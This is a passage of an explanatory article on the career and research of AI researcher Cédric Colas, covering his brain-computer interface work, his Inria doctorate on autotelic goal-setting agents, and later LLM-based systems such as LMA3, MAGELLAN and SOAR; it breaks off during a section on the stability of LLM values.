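# Cédric Colas: career and research, from the Inria Flowers team to MIT

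## Who is Cédric Colas, and where has Colas worked?

Cédric Colas is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who studies agents that set their own goals, and how language and contact with others shape what these agents learn. Colas completed a doctorate in Bordeaux in 2021 at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, then worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, and Jacob Andreas, who works on language and machine learning. Colas's research combines machine learning and developmental psychology. Colas often starts from something children do, such as inventing a game or acting on advice, and tries to build a machine that can do the same.

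The bibliography *Cédric Colas*, on the site CSAuthors, lists at least 43 papers from 2018 to 2025, but many works appear twice, once as a preprint and once in published form. ML Anthology's *Colas, Cédric*, which covers the main machine learning venues, lists 20 entries from 2018 to 2026.

### The ideas behind the work

Most of this research builds on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward over time. The agent, which may be a robot or a video game character, observes its situation, acts, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that a programmer has tied to success. It is usually trained to maximise a discounted sum, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead is worth about 7.3 now.

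RL agents have beaten people at chess, Go and many video games. In the doctoral thesis *Agents Autotéliques Vygostkiens* (2021), Colas argued that they still have little autonomy, because they usually work on a small set of tasks chosen in advance, each with a hand-written reward. This works for chess, where winning is easy to define, but it is a poor fit for a young child in a kitchen, who learns to open drawers, stack pans and pour water without anyone scoring the attempts.

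One answer to that problem is intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore or practise that comes from the learner rather than from an outside reward. A simple version rewards surprise, so the agent gets more reward the worse its prediction was. But such an agent can get stuck watching random static, which stays surprising even though there is nothing to learn from it. Researchers call this the "noisy TV problem". Levy, Colas and colleagues discuss it in *WorldLLM* (2025), along with a possible remedy, which is to reward improvement instead of surprise. An agent that gave the right outcome a probability of 10% last week and 60% today earns a reward, while one that gave a pattern of static 1% both times earns none. In work on goals, the corresponding signal is learning progress, or how fast performance on a goal is changing, which an agent can use to decide what to practise next.

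An autotelic agent represents, generates and pursues its own goals. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) traces the word to the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). The agent needs a way to describe a goal, such as "the green block is on the red one", and a way to check whether it has reached it. It then picks a goal, tries it, scores the attempt and learns from the score. Training a separate controller for every goal would be wasteful, so these agents generally use a goal-conditioned policy, a rule for choosing actions that takes the current goal as an input. What the agent learns while reaching for one block can then help it reach for another.

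Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language, first appeared in Colas's published work in 2023. People have written a great deal about which goals are worth pursuing, and an agent with access to an LLM can draw on that knowledge instead of rediscovering it.

### Before the doctorate: reading commands from brain signals

Colas's earliest documented affiliation is with the Brain & Behaviour Lab at Imperial College London, on a subject quite different from Colas's later work. Ortega, Colas and Faisal (2018) built a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a person control a machine through brain activity alone, and described it in *Compact Convolutional Neural Networks for Multi-Class, Personalised, Closed-Loop EEG-BCI*. Ortega and Colas contributed equally. The paper's affiliation line lists the laboratory but doesn't give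 Colas's position, so it is unclear whether Colas was a student or a staff member there.

The task came from the Cybathlon 2016, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. In one event, competitors race avatars in a video game. The avatars meet four kinds of obstacle, and the player has to produce the matching mental command for each. A wrong command, or none, slows the avatar down. The Imperial team recorded electrical activity through 64 electrodes on the scalp. Every 300 milliseconds, its software took the latest 1.2 seconds of signal, measured the power at 129 frequencies and arranged the values as small maps of the head. A convolutional neural network, which is suited to finding patterns in images, then sorted the maps into four mental activities: imagining moving the right hand, imagining moving the feet, relaxing, and humming silently. The user had chosen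 these from a longer list.

In live play, the system picked the right activity 47.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Races took 147 seconds on average, compared with 151 at the competition itself and about 60 for a flawless run. These results come from one 28-year-old volunteer, who was not the team's Cybathlon competitor, so they are weak evidence of how the system would do with other people. Another group had reached 76.7% in live use with five activities. Ortega and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be due to the competition's rules, which required the team to remove eye-movement signals before decoding.

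More generally, Ortega and colleagues concluded that accuracies reported from offline tests often overstate how well a system works in use. When they trained the network on recordings made while the volunteer watched videos of the game, it scored systematically better in offline tests than in actual play. With recordings from real races, the offline score was close to the live one.

Colas kept an interest in measurement after changing fields. The CSAuthors bibliography lists a 2018 paper on how many times researchers should repeat a reinforcement learning (RL) experiment from different random starting points (random seeds), and a 2019 guide to comparing RL algorithms statistically.

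### The doctorate at Inria Bordeaux

Colas had moved to Inria in Bordeaux by the time the brain-computer paper appeared in 2018, which lists it as a present address. That year Colas also published a first paper with Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Olivier Sigaud, on separating exploration from the later refinement of a skill. On an older, undated homepage, Colas names both as doctoral supervisors and gives the thesis's English title, *Towards Vygotskian Autotelic Agents*, with a subtitle about learning skills through goals, language and intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning. Colas defended the thesis, in computer science, on 30 June 2021.

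"Vygotskian" refers to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that language and social exchange, once internalised, become tools of thought. A child who has heard a parent talk through a task may later talk through it alone, first aloud and then silently. The thesis applies this idea to machines. Its two parts, the first on goals and the second on language, contain five computational studies.

Colas did this work in the Flowers team, which Oudeyer has headed since 2008. The team describes its subject as "sensorimotor, cognitive and social development in humans and machines". Its members build machines and robots meant to keep developing throughout their lives, taking animal development as a model. They also use computer and robotic models to understand people, for instance how languages evolve and how children acquire them. This interest in people helps explain why Colas has published experiments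 with human participants as well as algorithms.

Some of Colas's work from these years falls outside the thesis topic. In 2021 Colas was first author of a paper on EpidemiOptim, a toolbox for finding good control policies in models of epidemics, with Mélanie Prague, Rodolphe Thiébaut and others. Colas's homepage also links to personal projects that use research algorithms for "alternative mostly useless purposes".

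A year after the defence, Colas was still in Bordeaux. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) lists Inria Bordeaux as Colas's only address. The article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2022 and set out the programme that much of the later work follows.

### MIT and the INTERACT fellowship

According to Colas's homepage, the next step was to work at MIT with Tenenbaum and Andreas on "autotelic agents able to learn from humans and others using program synthesis methods". Program synthesis means automatically writing computer programs that meet a given specification or set of examples. Colas's first paper with Andreas came out in 2023.

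A Marie Skłodowska-Curie Global Fellowship supported Colas during this period. This European Union grant pays for a researcher to work outside Europe and then return to a European host. The project, INTERACT (grant number 101065949), has a full title that begins *Help Me Grow: Artificial Cognitive Development via Human-Agent Interactions*. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, Colas applied under a 2021 call, with Tenenbaum as supervisor at MIT and Oudeyer at Inria.

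The plan combined three families of methods. Two of them, intrinsically motivated learning and conversation between people and machines, continued the Bordeaux work. The third, Bayesian program induction, was closer to Tenenbaum's field. In this method, the learner considers many small programs that might explain what it has seen, and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence and seemed plausible beforehand. A person can read such a program more easily than the millions of numbers inside a neural network, so the project description promises AI systems that are more "interpretable, performant and adaptive".

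CORDIS lists three objectives:

1. to build autonomous agents that learn to write programs to solve problems, with occasional human guidance;
2. to study how people and machines talk to each other, through experiments on the web, including what sort of guidance people give, how it affects learning and what they think of the experience;
3. to scale the approach up to building things in the video game Minecraft, with real players as guides.

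For the third objective, Colas planned a secondment with Thomas Wolf, chief science officer of Hugging Face, a company known for open-source language technology. The plan also included an advisory board of an entrepreneur and scientists from developmental psychology and human-robot interaction.

The publications suggest that the project followed at least part of this plan. CORDIS's results page for *Help Me Grow* lists ten papers under the grant, two from 2023, two from 2024 and six from 2025. Several match the first objective, including one on generating programming puzzles and one on language models that improve at writing programs. *Language and Experience* (2025) clearly matches the second. For that study, Colas, Mills and colleagues recruited 122 people online to play unfamiliar video games, some of them with written advice from an earlier player. The third objective is harder to trace,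 because none of the ten titles mentions Minecraft and Wolf is not among the authors. The Hugging Face stay may still have taken place, since secondments do not always lead to papers, but it is documented only as a plan.

Other papers on the list go beyond the three objectives. One is about how people choose which goals to practise, and another is about how texts change when language models pass them along a chain. The fellowship seems to have supported broader research than its description suggests, and much of that research still involved Bordeaux.

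### The present post

No dated source shows which post Colas holds in late 2026. The last documented affiliation is MIT, listed on *Language and Experience* in September 2025. Three months earlier, *WorldLLM* listed Colas under both MIT and the Flowers team. A paper with Andreas, Megha Srivastava and Dorsa Sadigh came out in a journal in 2026, but its preprint dates from 2024, so the publication date doesn't show where Colas works now. The homepage uses the word "currently" without giving a date.

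The website of ISIR, a Paris robotics laboratory, has a page titled *Cedric Colas* under its machine learning team, MLIA. The page lists publications, including papers that Colas wrote with Sigaud, but gives no job, so it is weak evidence that Colas worked there.

### Collaborators

Oudeyer is Colas's most frequent co-author, with 18 of the 20 papers in the ML Anthology list. Andreas co-wrote the other two. Tenenbaum is missing from the list because it leaves out CogSci, the cognitive science conference where the joint papers with Colas appeared. The table groups the main collaborators by line of work and gives the years their papers with Colas came out.

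| Line of work | Main collaborators | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that set and practise their own goals | Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Olivier Sigaud, Mohamed Chetouani | 2018–2025 |
| Choosing training tasks in a useful order | Rémy Portelas, Katja Hofmann | 2019–2020 |
| Language as a tool for generating goals | Tristan Karch, Ahmed Akakzia, Clément Moulin-Frier, Peter Dominey | 2020–2022 |
| LLMs that generate goals, puzzles and programs | Laetitia Teodorescu, Julien Pourcel, Marc-Alexandre Côté | 2023–2025 |
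| How people choose their goals | Gaia Molinaro, Anne Collins | 2024 |
| Cultural transmission between LLMs | Jérémy Perez, Grgur Kovač, Maxime Derex | 2025 |
| Learning from advice, and language as a guide for RL | Jacob Andreas, Joshua Tenenbaum, Noah Goodman, Megha Srivastava | 2023–2026 |

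## What did the doctoral research show about machines that set their own goals?

In his thesis, *Agents Autotéliques Vygostkiens*, Colas proposed letting RL agents choose their own goals and training them with goal-conditioned RL, so that they would not be limited to a short list of tasks with hand-written rewards. Developmental robotics already had robots that explored by setting themselves goals, but most relied on a stored list of past movements and their outcomes. In the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), Colas, Karch and colleagues explain that such methods often generalise poorly and need hand-made preprocessing to handle images. Neural networks trained by RL do better on both counts, but engineers usually still picked their goals. The thesis combined these networks with the self-chosen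 goals of developmental robotics.

### What a goal consists of, and how an agent picks one

The survey writes a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a description of the goal that the policy takes as input and R is the function that checks success. If the goal is for a robot arm to push a cube to a spot on a table, z is the spot's coordinates, and R might return 1 when the cube is close enough to the spot and 0 otherwise. For a goal in words, such as "grow any blue object", z is a numerical encoding of the sentence, and R checks whether the sentence is true of the scene. A goal can also be a limit. In *EpidemiOptim* (2020), a toolbox that lets epidemiologists and optimisation researchers combine their models and algorithms, one agent tries to keep the costs of a simulated epidemic within bounds it has picked.

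The agent stores what happened in each attempt and relabels some of these data with a different goal before learning from them. If the arm tried to push a cube to the left corner but the cube ended up on the right, the agent can still learn from the attempt as an example of how to push a cube to the right.

An agent that picks goals at random wastes time on trivial and impossible ones. It can instead prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, which it reaches some of the time, but it can then get stuck on goals that depend on luck, much as an agent that seeks surprise gets stuck watching static. An agent avoids this problem if it chooses goals by learning progress, meaning how quickly it is improving at them. Other methods favour goals unlike those the agent has tried before.

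Agents differ in how much of this work they do themselves. Under the survey's broad definition, an agent is autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied the list of possible goals and the function that scores each one. Of the 27 systems that Colas and colleagues classify, 12 relied on designers for both the goal descriptions and the rewards, and only six learned both. CURIOUS, the second system described below, is among the 12, and IMAGINE, the third, is among the six.

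### GEP-PG: exploring first, learning afterwards

The earliest of the three systems used self-chosen goals to solve a task that someone else had set. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) started from a weakness in DDPG, a standard RL algorithm that explores by adding random noise to its actions. One test was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach a flag on a hill. The car earns 100 points at the flag and loses a few whenever it accelerates. Until it reaches the flag, accelerating only loses it points, so DDPG tends to learn to keep the car still.

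GEP-PG works in two stages. In the first, a goal exploration process tries some random policies and records what each one led to. It then picks a random outcome as a goal, finds the stored policy that came closest to it, changes that policy slightly and tries again. An attempt that misses the goal is still useful because it may produce an outcome the agent hasn't seen before. This stage records the task's reward but doesn't use it. In the second stage, DDPG learns from the recorded data in the usual way.

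On Mountain Car, goal exploration with a simple policy reached the flag after 3,875 steps on average. DDPG reached it within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials, or 42% with a better kind of noise that perturbs the network. But this is weak evidence for the value of goals, because the exploration process was already finding the flag in its opening phase, when it was trying random policies and had not yet drawn a goal. It helped mainly by ignoring the misleading reward.

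The second test, Half-Cheetah, is a better test. The agent controls six joints of a simulated two-legged body, which has to run as fast as it can. In the exploration stage, the agent started with 50 random policies and then drew 450 goals, each combining an average speed and a lowest head height. The table gives the average final score over 20 runs and the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differed.

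| Method on Half-Cheetah | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, noise on actions | 3,596 | 1,102 |
| GEP-PG, noise on actions | 4,521 | 738 |
| DDPG, noise on the network | 4,961 | 1,288 |
| GEP-PG, noise on the network | 5,740 | 573 |
| Goal exploration alone | 2,105 | 881 |

Goal exploration alone did badly, but the data it gathered made DDPG better and more consistent. On Mountain Car, however, goal exploration alone beat combining it with DDPG. By the time the paper came out, a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, had already overtaken DDPG on Half-Cheetah. The thesis pairs GEP-PG with a second study, ME-ES, which also used this kind of exploration on tasks where rewards are hard to find.

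### CURIOUS: practising what is improving

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) dropped the outside task. A simulated robot arm faced a table with two cubes and had four types of goal: reach a point with the gripper, push a cube to a spot on the table, move a cube to a point in space, and stack one cube on the other. Each type covers infinitely many goals because the target can be anywhere within a region. Some experiments added goals of pushing other cubes, which were impossible because those cubes moved at random beyond the arm's reach.

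A single neural network handled every goal. Its input combined the state of the scene, the target and a label for the goal type. To decide what to practise, the agent spent about a tenth of its episodes testing itself on goal types drawn at random. Its competence at a type was the share of successes in the last 300 of these tests, and its learning progress, LP, was that share minus the share in the 300 tests before. It then chose goal type i with probability

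p(i) = ε × 1/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

where N is the number of goal types and ε is the share of choices left to chance, 0.4 in the experiments. Here is how it works for three goal types. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Goal type | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Size of LP | Probability of practising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 96% | 98% | 0.02 | 19% |
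| Push | 40% | 58% | 0.18 | 67% |
| Stack | 0% | 0% | 0 | 13% |

For pushing, chance contributes 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133 and progress contributes 0.6 × 0.18/0.20 = 0.54, for a total of about 67%. The agent has nearly mastered reaching and can't yet stack at all, so it spends most of its time on pushing. It still tries stacking now and then, which lets it detect when stacking has become learnable.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that a loss counts as much as a gain. If success at reaching later fell from 98% to 80% while pushing kept improving at the same rate, each would have an LP of size 0.18, and the agent would practise each 43% of the time. Counting losses matters because a network that trains on one skill often loses another. The agent also used these probabilities to decide which stored experiences to learn from, so a type of goal whose success rate was changing fast got more practice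 and more of the training data. Earlier systems had used learning progress to choose goals, but using it to choose stored experiences was new.

Colas and colleagues first compared a single network with a set of separate networks, one per goal type. With four achievable goal types and four impossible ones, the single network learned the achievable ones in about 250,000 episodes, while the separate networks took about 450,000. The researchers then compared agents that chose goals by learning progress with agents that chose at random. Partway through training, they shifted the agents' perception of one cube, and success at pushing that cube fell sharply. The agents that followed learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while those that chose at random took 78,000. In another experiment, with zero, four or seven impossible goal types, the advantage of learning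 progress grew with the number of impossible types, which suggests that most of the benefit came from not wasting time on them.

The agents also developed in recognisable phases. In the five runs that the paper plots, they always learned reaching first and pushing second, but the order of the other two skills varied. A few lucky early successes at one of these skills raised the agent's learning progress on it, which led the agent to practise it more and succeed more often. The team compared this to children, whose individual experience also affects what they learn and when.

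The goal types and their rewards were all hand-written, though, so the agent could choose goals only from a short list of types. Colas and colleagues reported quick tests with up to ten achievable types and expected the method to fail with many more.

### IMAGINE: goals made out of words

An agent like CURIOUS can't come up with a kind of goal that nobody gave it. Children do this all the time, often by combining familiar words in new ways. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce this ability in an agent called IMAGINE. They placed it in Playground, a flat simulated world containing three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. It could move around, grasp objects, and grow animals with food or water and plants with water.

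The agent began with no goals. A scripted partner, standing in for a parent, watched each episode and described what had happened, for example "grasp red lion". The agent added each new sentence to its list of goals. It also learned to score itself by training a classifier to distinguish scenes the partner had described with a given sentence from scenes where the partner had left that sentence out. This classifier served as the reward function, so no person had to write one.

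The agent created new goals by swapping words in sentences it already knew. If two known sentences differed by one word, it treated those two words as interchangeable. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" allowed it to swap "grasp" and "grow", so it could turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which it had never heard. Many of the imagined goals were useless, such as "grow red lamp", and only about 45% were achievable.

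The world had 256 achievable goals, and the partner never mentioned some of them. On these unmentioned goals, agents that imagined new goals succeeded 76% of the time, against 51% for agents that did not. For example, the partner never said that plants could grow. When first asked to grow one, the agent treated it like an animal and was as likely to bring food as water. The agent also tried to feed furniture. But its classifier already correctly identified that only water worked on plants, and once the agent began setting itself the goal of growing them, it gradually switched to water.

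Several further experiments show what the improvement depended on:

- When the team made more of the imagined goals unachievable, the agents still explored more, but they no longer did significantly better on unmentioned goals. Random strings of words didn't help there either.
- The policy had to process each object separately with the same small network. A policy that took in the whole scene at once succeeded only about 15% of the time, with or without imagination.
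- The partner did not have to be there all the time. When it was present for a random 10% of episodes, imaginative agents did about as well as unimaginative ones with a constant partner. When all its feedback came in the first 10% of episodes, they did better than that.

IMAGINE went beyond the goals it had been given, but not very far. Every new goal rearranged words the partner had used, in a grammar with three verbs. The partner's descriptions were always accurate. The agent received each object's type, colour, size and position directly, so it didn't have to learn to identify these from images.

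The thesis's last study, LGB, used language differently. It trained a world model, an internal account of how the environment works, to generate several possible futures that all fit the same description. An agent that fails to reach one can then try another.

### How much to trust the comparisons

Two runs of the same RL algorithm can end with very different scores, because the random seed affects both how the network starts out and what the agent tries. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed how easily this leads to false conclusions. They compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm on Half-Cheetah, with five different seeds in each set, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). With so few runs, one common test, the bootstrap, gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They recommended using Welch's t-test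 with a threshold stricter than 5% and correcting for the number of comparisons. They also advised starting with at least 20 runs of each algorithm to estimate the variation, then using more seeds than the standard calculation suggests. Their follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares several tests by how often they raise false alarms and how often they catch real differences. The main experiments on CURIOUS and IMAGINE used only ten seeds per condition, but the key differences were large, with p-values of 0.0001 or less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, at the run-to-run variation it measured, confirming a gain of two percentage points takes about 99 seeds per method, which it says almost nobody runs.

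### What the early systems left open

These systems are now mostly of historical interest. They worked in small simulations, and none of them learned from camera images or dealt with a real person. Designers also decided in advance what kinds of outcome could count as a goal, either by choosing what to measure, as in GEP-PG, or by writing the partner's grammar, as in IMAGINE. Colas and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their survey. They list as open problems goals that unfold over time, such as jumping twice, and goals about the agent's own knowledge, such as learning to knit to make a friend a pullover. They also note that an agent that invents its own goals is hard to evaluate, because a fixed set of test goals covers only what the experimenter thought of. By 2023, they had built an agent that needed no hand-coded goals or rewards, although its world consisted of text.

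### Do people choose goals this way?

CURIOUS drew on models of how infants develop. Two experiments had already suggested that learning progress guides human choices when Molinaro, Colas and colleagues looked more closely at what kind of progress people track, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

In one experiment, 175 university students played an online game about making potions. In each round, the player picked one of six potions, added ingredients in some order, and saw whether the flask filled. Some potions needed two steps and others four. One of the four-step recipes joined two of the shorter ones, so a player who noticed this could save a lot of time. After 12 practice rounds, players could choose freely for 144 rounds, and they earned nothing for success.

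The usual measure of learning progress has a problem in a game like this. Imagine trying to open a combination lock. Every attempt fails until the last one, so performance doesn't change and measured progress is zero. Yet each failure rules out a combination, and the person knows it. Molinaro and colleagues call this latent learning progress, because it depends on what the learner knows about the task and doesn't show in the results. They tracked it with the quantity

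1 − (sequences tried) / (sequences possible)

and set it to zero once the player had found the recipe. A four-step potion has 24 possible sequences. After 18 different failures the value is 0.25, which means the player is close to the answer, while ordinary learning progress is still zero.

The team then compared models of how players chose potions. Each model gives a potion g a value V for each factor the player might care about, such as past success or latent progress, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(β₁V₁(g) + β₂V₂(g) + …). The weights β measure how much each factor matters to a given player. The team scored each model on how well it accounted for the participants, with the scores of all the models adding up to 1. All the models included past performance. The one that added latent progress fitted best, scoring 0.63, compared with 0.22 for latent progress plus a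 preference related to the shared recipes and 0.12 for ordinary learning progress. On average, players favoured potions they had not yet mastered but were close to working out.

Many players stuck with one potion until they had solved it and then moved on. A group of eight kept making a few potions they were good at. They succeeded 67% of the time while they could choose, but only 46% in a final test that covered every potion. Latent progress still mattered in all four groups the researchers identified.

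These results support the general idea behind CURIOUS, that learners seek goals on which they are making progress, but they are evidence against using its formula to describe people. Under that formula, every unsolved potion in this game would have a learning progress of zero until the first success, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one it had nearly worked out. For this reason, Molinaro and colleagues suggest building latent progress into artificial agents.

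However, the game was designed to separate the two kinds of progress. Each potion had a short list of possible recipes and the feedback was always reliable, so players could easily track what was left to try. Players also chose goals from a menu instead of inventing their own. Molinaro and colleagues say that their formula is specific to this task and that a general definition is still needed. It is hard to see how counting the remaining options, which works for a lock, would apply to learning to ride a bicycle.

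## Why did Colas bring culture and language models into this research?

The agents from Colas's doctorate learned almost entirely alone, or with a scripted partner. People get goals such as learning the piano or finishing college from others. In the 2022 perspective in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Colas and colleagues argued that machines would need the same kind of influence to develop a comparable range of goals. Colas and Tristan Karch were joint first authors, and Clément Moulin-Frier and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer were co-authors.

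### The case for culture

The article mainly criticises existing autotelic agents for having goals that were too concrete, typically making the camera image match a particular picture. Most agents could also aim only at the kinds of outcome they had already experienced, so they couldn't pursue anything really new. According to the article, RL agents were also still poor at generalising, combining skills and learning from few attempts.

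Colas and colleagues linked these limits to the influence of Jean Piaget, the psychologist who showed how children set their own goals and develop by acting on the physical world. They wanted to add Vygotsky's emphasis on learning from other people. Vygotsky described a "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks a child can manage with help but not alone. A Vygotskian agent would first get descriptions, plans and advice from others, then learn to produce them for itself.

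Language could help such an agent in two ways. The first benefit comes from understanding language. An agent that hears "red" applied to many different objects learns to pay attention to colour. If it has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on the table, it can often put blue objects on the table without further training. Words also contain hints about how to do things. "Fry the gharble" suggests using oil and a pan, even to someone who doesn't know what a gharble is.

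The other benefit comes from producing language. The article describes agents that caption their own behaviour, write plans, explain their answers or, like IMAGINE, invent goals. Some use the words directly, as when a lower-level controller follows a plan. In others, practice at producing language improves the network's internal representations, even if the output is never used.

Researchers disagree about how much human thought depends on language. Animals and infants who can't yet speak already show complex thinking, so language can't be necessary for all of it. Colas and colleagues took the middle position that some of our higher abilities need language to develop. Their evidence from machines is suggestive but piecemeal, because it comes from separate systems that each show one or two of these abilities. None of these systems had developed among people in the way they recommend. They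 also acknowledged that exposure to culture might not be enough, and that agents may need some built-in capacity for working with others.

### What the article said about LLMs and their risks

The article called LLMs "(imperfect) cultural models" because the text they learn from contains people's values, customs and common sense. An agent could ask an LLM for interesting goals, for the likely result of an action, or for advice when it got stuck.

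Colas and colleagues also warned that LLMs pass on false information and harmful biases. An agent that relied on one might behave harmfully and reinforce stereotypes and inequalities. They wanted such agents to fit the needs of particular users, tasks and contexts, and said this would require progress on reducing bias and on alignment methods.

Another concern in the article was that culture can keep people from good ideas. Knowing that knives are usually in kitchens saves a lot of searching, but cultural support for the view that the Sun circles the Earth delayed acceptance of a better theory. The article proposed teaching agents to think critically, as schools teach children. Agents would run experiments to test what they had been told, and could then edit their cultural models and negotiate the changes with others. The article also recommended that the people who train these models choose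 the cultural input as carefully as they raise their children.

### LMA3: a language model in place of a partner

Colas was first of five authors on a 2023 paper about LMA3, a system that put part of this programme into practice. IMAGINE had needed a scripted partner and could only make small changes to the partner's sentences. Colas and colleagues replaced the partner with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which they used as a rough model of human interests and common sense.

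LMA3 plays CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. At each of 25 steps, the agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks one of the 30 to 50 available actions, such as opening the fridge. ChatGPT then reads a record of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not it was pursuing them. A separate ChatGPT query checks whether the agent did achieve them.

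For roughly the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises goals from this growing list. After that, ChatGPT also proposes harder goals and breaks each one into two to four goals the agent has already mastered. For example, it split a meal of roasted potato and fried apple into dicing and frying the apple, slicing the potato, and cooking the potato in the oven.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, while a comparison agent had only the 69 that the researchers had written for it. The count of 9,000 somewhat overstates the variety, since "grab" and "pick up" can describe the same action. LMA3 also reached 98% of the 69 hand-written goals, but only after the researchers searched its stored attempts with a function that recognised those goals. ChatGPT's descriptions of the attempts had sometimes left them out and covered other things the agent had done.

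Much of the variety depended on how the researchers wrote the prompt. When they replaced 11 simple example goals with 11 more elaborate ones, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient", the agent found far more goals. ChatGPT's own proposals added only a little, and its complex goals were all variations on preparing a recipe.

The learning method was deliberately crude to limit the cost of calling ChatGPT, which was still about $240 per run. The kitchen was identical in every episode, so the agent stored the shortest sequence of actions that had reached each goal and replayed it. A stored sequence could easily fail if an object, such as the knife, was moved.

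A more basic weakness is that ChatGPT was used to judge success. In a comparison with human labels on 100 episodes, it rejected 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of failures. These error rates matter most for hard goals. If an agent succeeded in 50 of 1,000 attempts, ChatGPT would accept about 46 of the successes and about 86 of the 950 failures, so around 65% of the accepted attempts would actually be failures. The storage rule could make this worse, because a short sequence that ChatGPT wrongly accepted would replace a longer one that worked.

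### MAGELLAN: predicting where practice will pay off

LMA3 did not track its own progress, though Colas and colleagues suggested adding this. CURIOUS had used learning progress to choose what to practise, but it only had to track a few types of goal. With tens of thousands of goals, testing the agent on each one takes too long, and grouping them requires an expert who knows which goals are alike.

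*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), on which Colas was fourth of seven authors, used an LLM to predict progress instead. The LLM, a small model called Flan-T5, takes a goal and a description of the scene as input, and an added network turns its internal representation into a probability of success. The predictor learns from the agent's 5,000 most recent results. It learns to represent related goals similarly, so success at growing a carrot can also raise its estimate for growing a tomato.

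The system also keeps older copies of the predictor. It measures learning progress and picks goals much as CURIOUS did, but it compares the predictions of the current and older copies instead of results from test episodes.

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text world in which the agent uses water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water. Only about 0.1% involved growing carnivores, which takes at least ten actions. The table compares MAGELLAN with four other ways to estimate progress. "ALP" stands for absolute learning progress and "EK" for expert knowledge. Each error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates on goals the agent had not trained on.

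| Method | How it estimates success | Needs expert groups? | Error on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | Predicts it with an LLM | No | 0.11 |
| Online-ALP | Averages past attempts at the same goal | No | 0.53 |
| EK-Online-ALP | Averages past attempts within a group | Yes | 0.09 |
| Eval-ALP | Regularly tests every goal | No | Not measured |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Regularly tests a sample from each group | Yes | Not measured |

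The two methods that rely on regular testing required too many resources for the full training comparison, so the team added an agent that chose goals at random. Over 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach 90% success on all four kinds of achievable goal (grasping objects, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores). EK-Online-ALP learned faster, but it had a large advantage because the researchers had put all the impossible goals in a separate group. They say it would have failed completely without this.

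MAGELLAN also worked well when the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training, provided the agent was already making progress. When it wasn't, EK-Online-ALP was faster at finding new goals to work on. The predictions were least accurate for carnivores, with an average error of 0.30.

MAGELLAN solves a different part of the problem from LMA3. Its agent took goals from a fixed list instead of inventing them, and the game, rather than an LLM, checked whether it had succeeded. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world learning because they used small models in a tightly controlled environment.

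### SOAR: learning from failed programs

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) applied a related idea to writing code. Colas, the second author, supervised the work jointly with Oudeyer. Their system, SOAR, tackles ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. An LLM writes 3,000 Python programs for each puzzle, then makes 3,000 attempts to improve them. A program that fails is still a correct answer to a different puzzle, the one whose solution is the grid it produced. SOAR trains the LLM on these relabelled failures as well as on its successes, then searches again. In July 2025, the best single model solved 45.5% of the 400 public test puzzles, up from 26.25% without this training, and five models together solved 52%. These results are for the open models of the time and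 don't show how well AI does on ARC-AGI in late 2026. Even then, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.25% with a single program per puzzle and no search.

### Do language models have stable values?

If an LLM is to serve as a cultural model, it matters which values it expresses and whether they stay the same. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), using questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Colas was fourth of six authors. The main tests covered ten personal values, such as benevolence and power, and six cultural ones, such as individualism.

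The team gave the questions to GPT-3.5 in contexts that should have made no difference. Sometimes the questions followed a short conversation about chess, grammar, history, a poem or a joke. Other times they followed a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music, or were written as computer code instead of chat. The researchers asked each question separately and repeated the questionnaire 50 times with the answer options in different orders.

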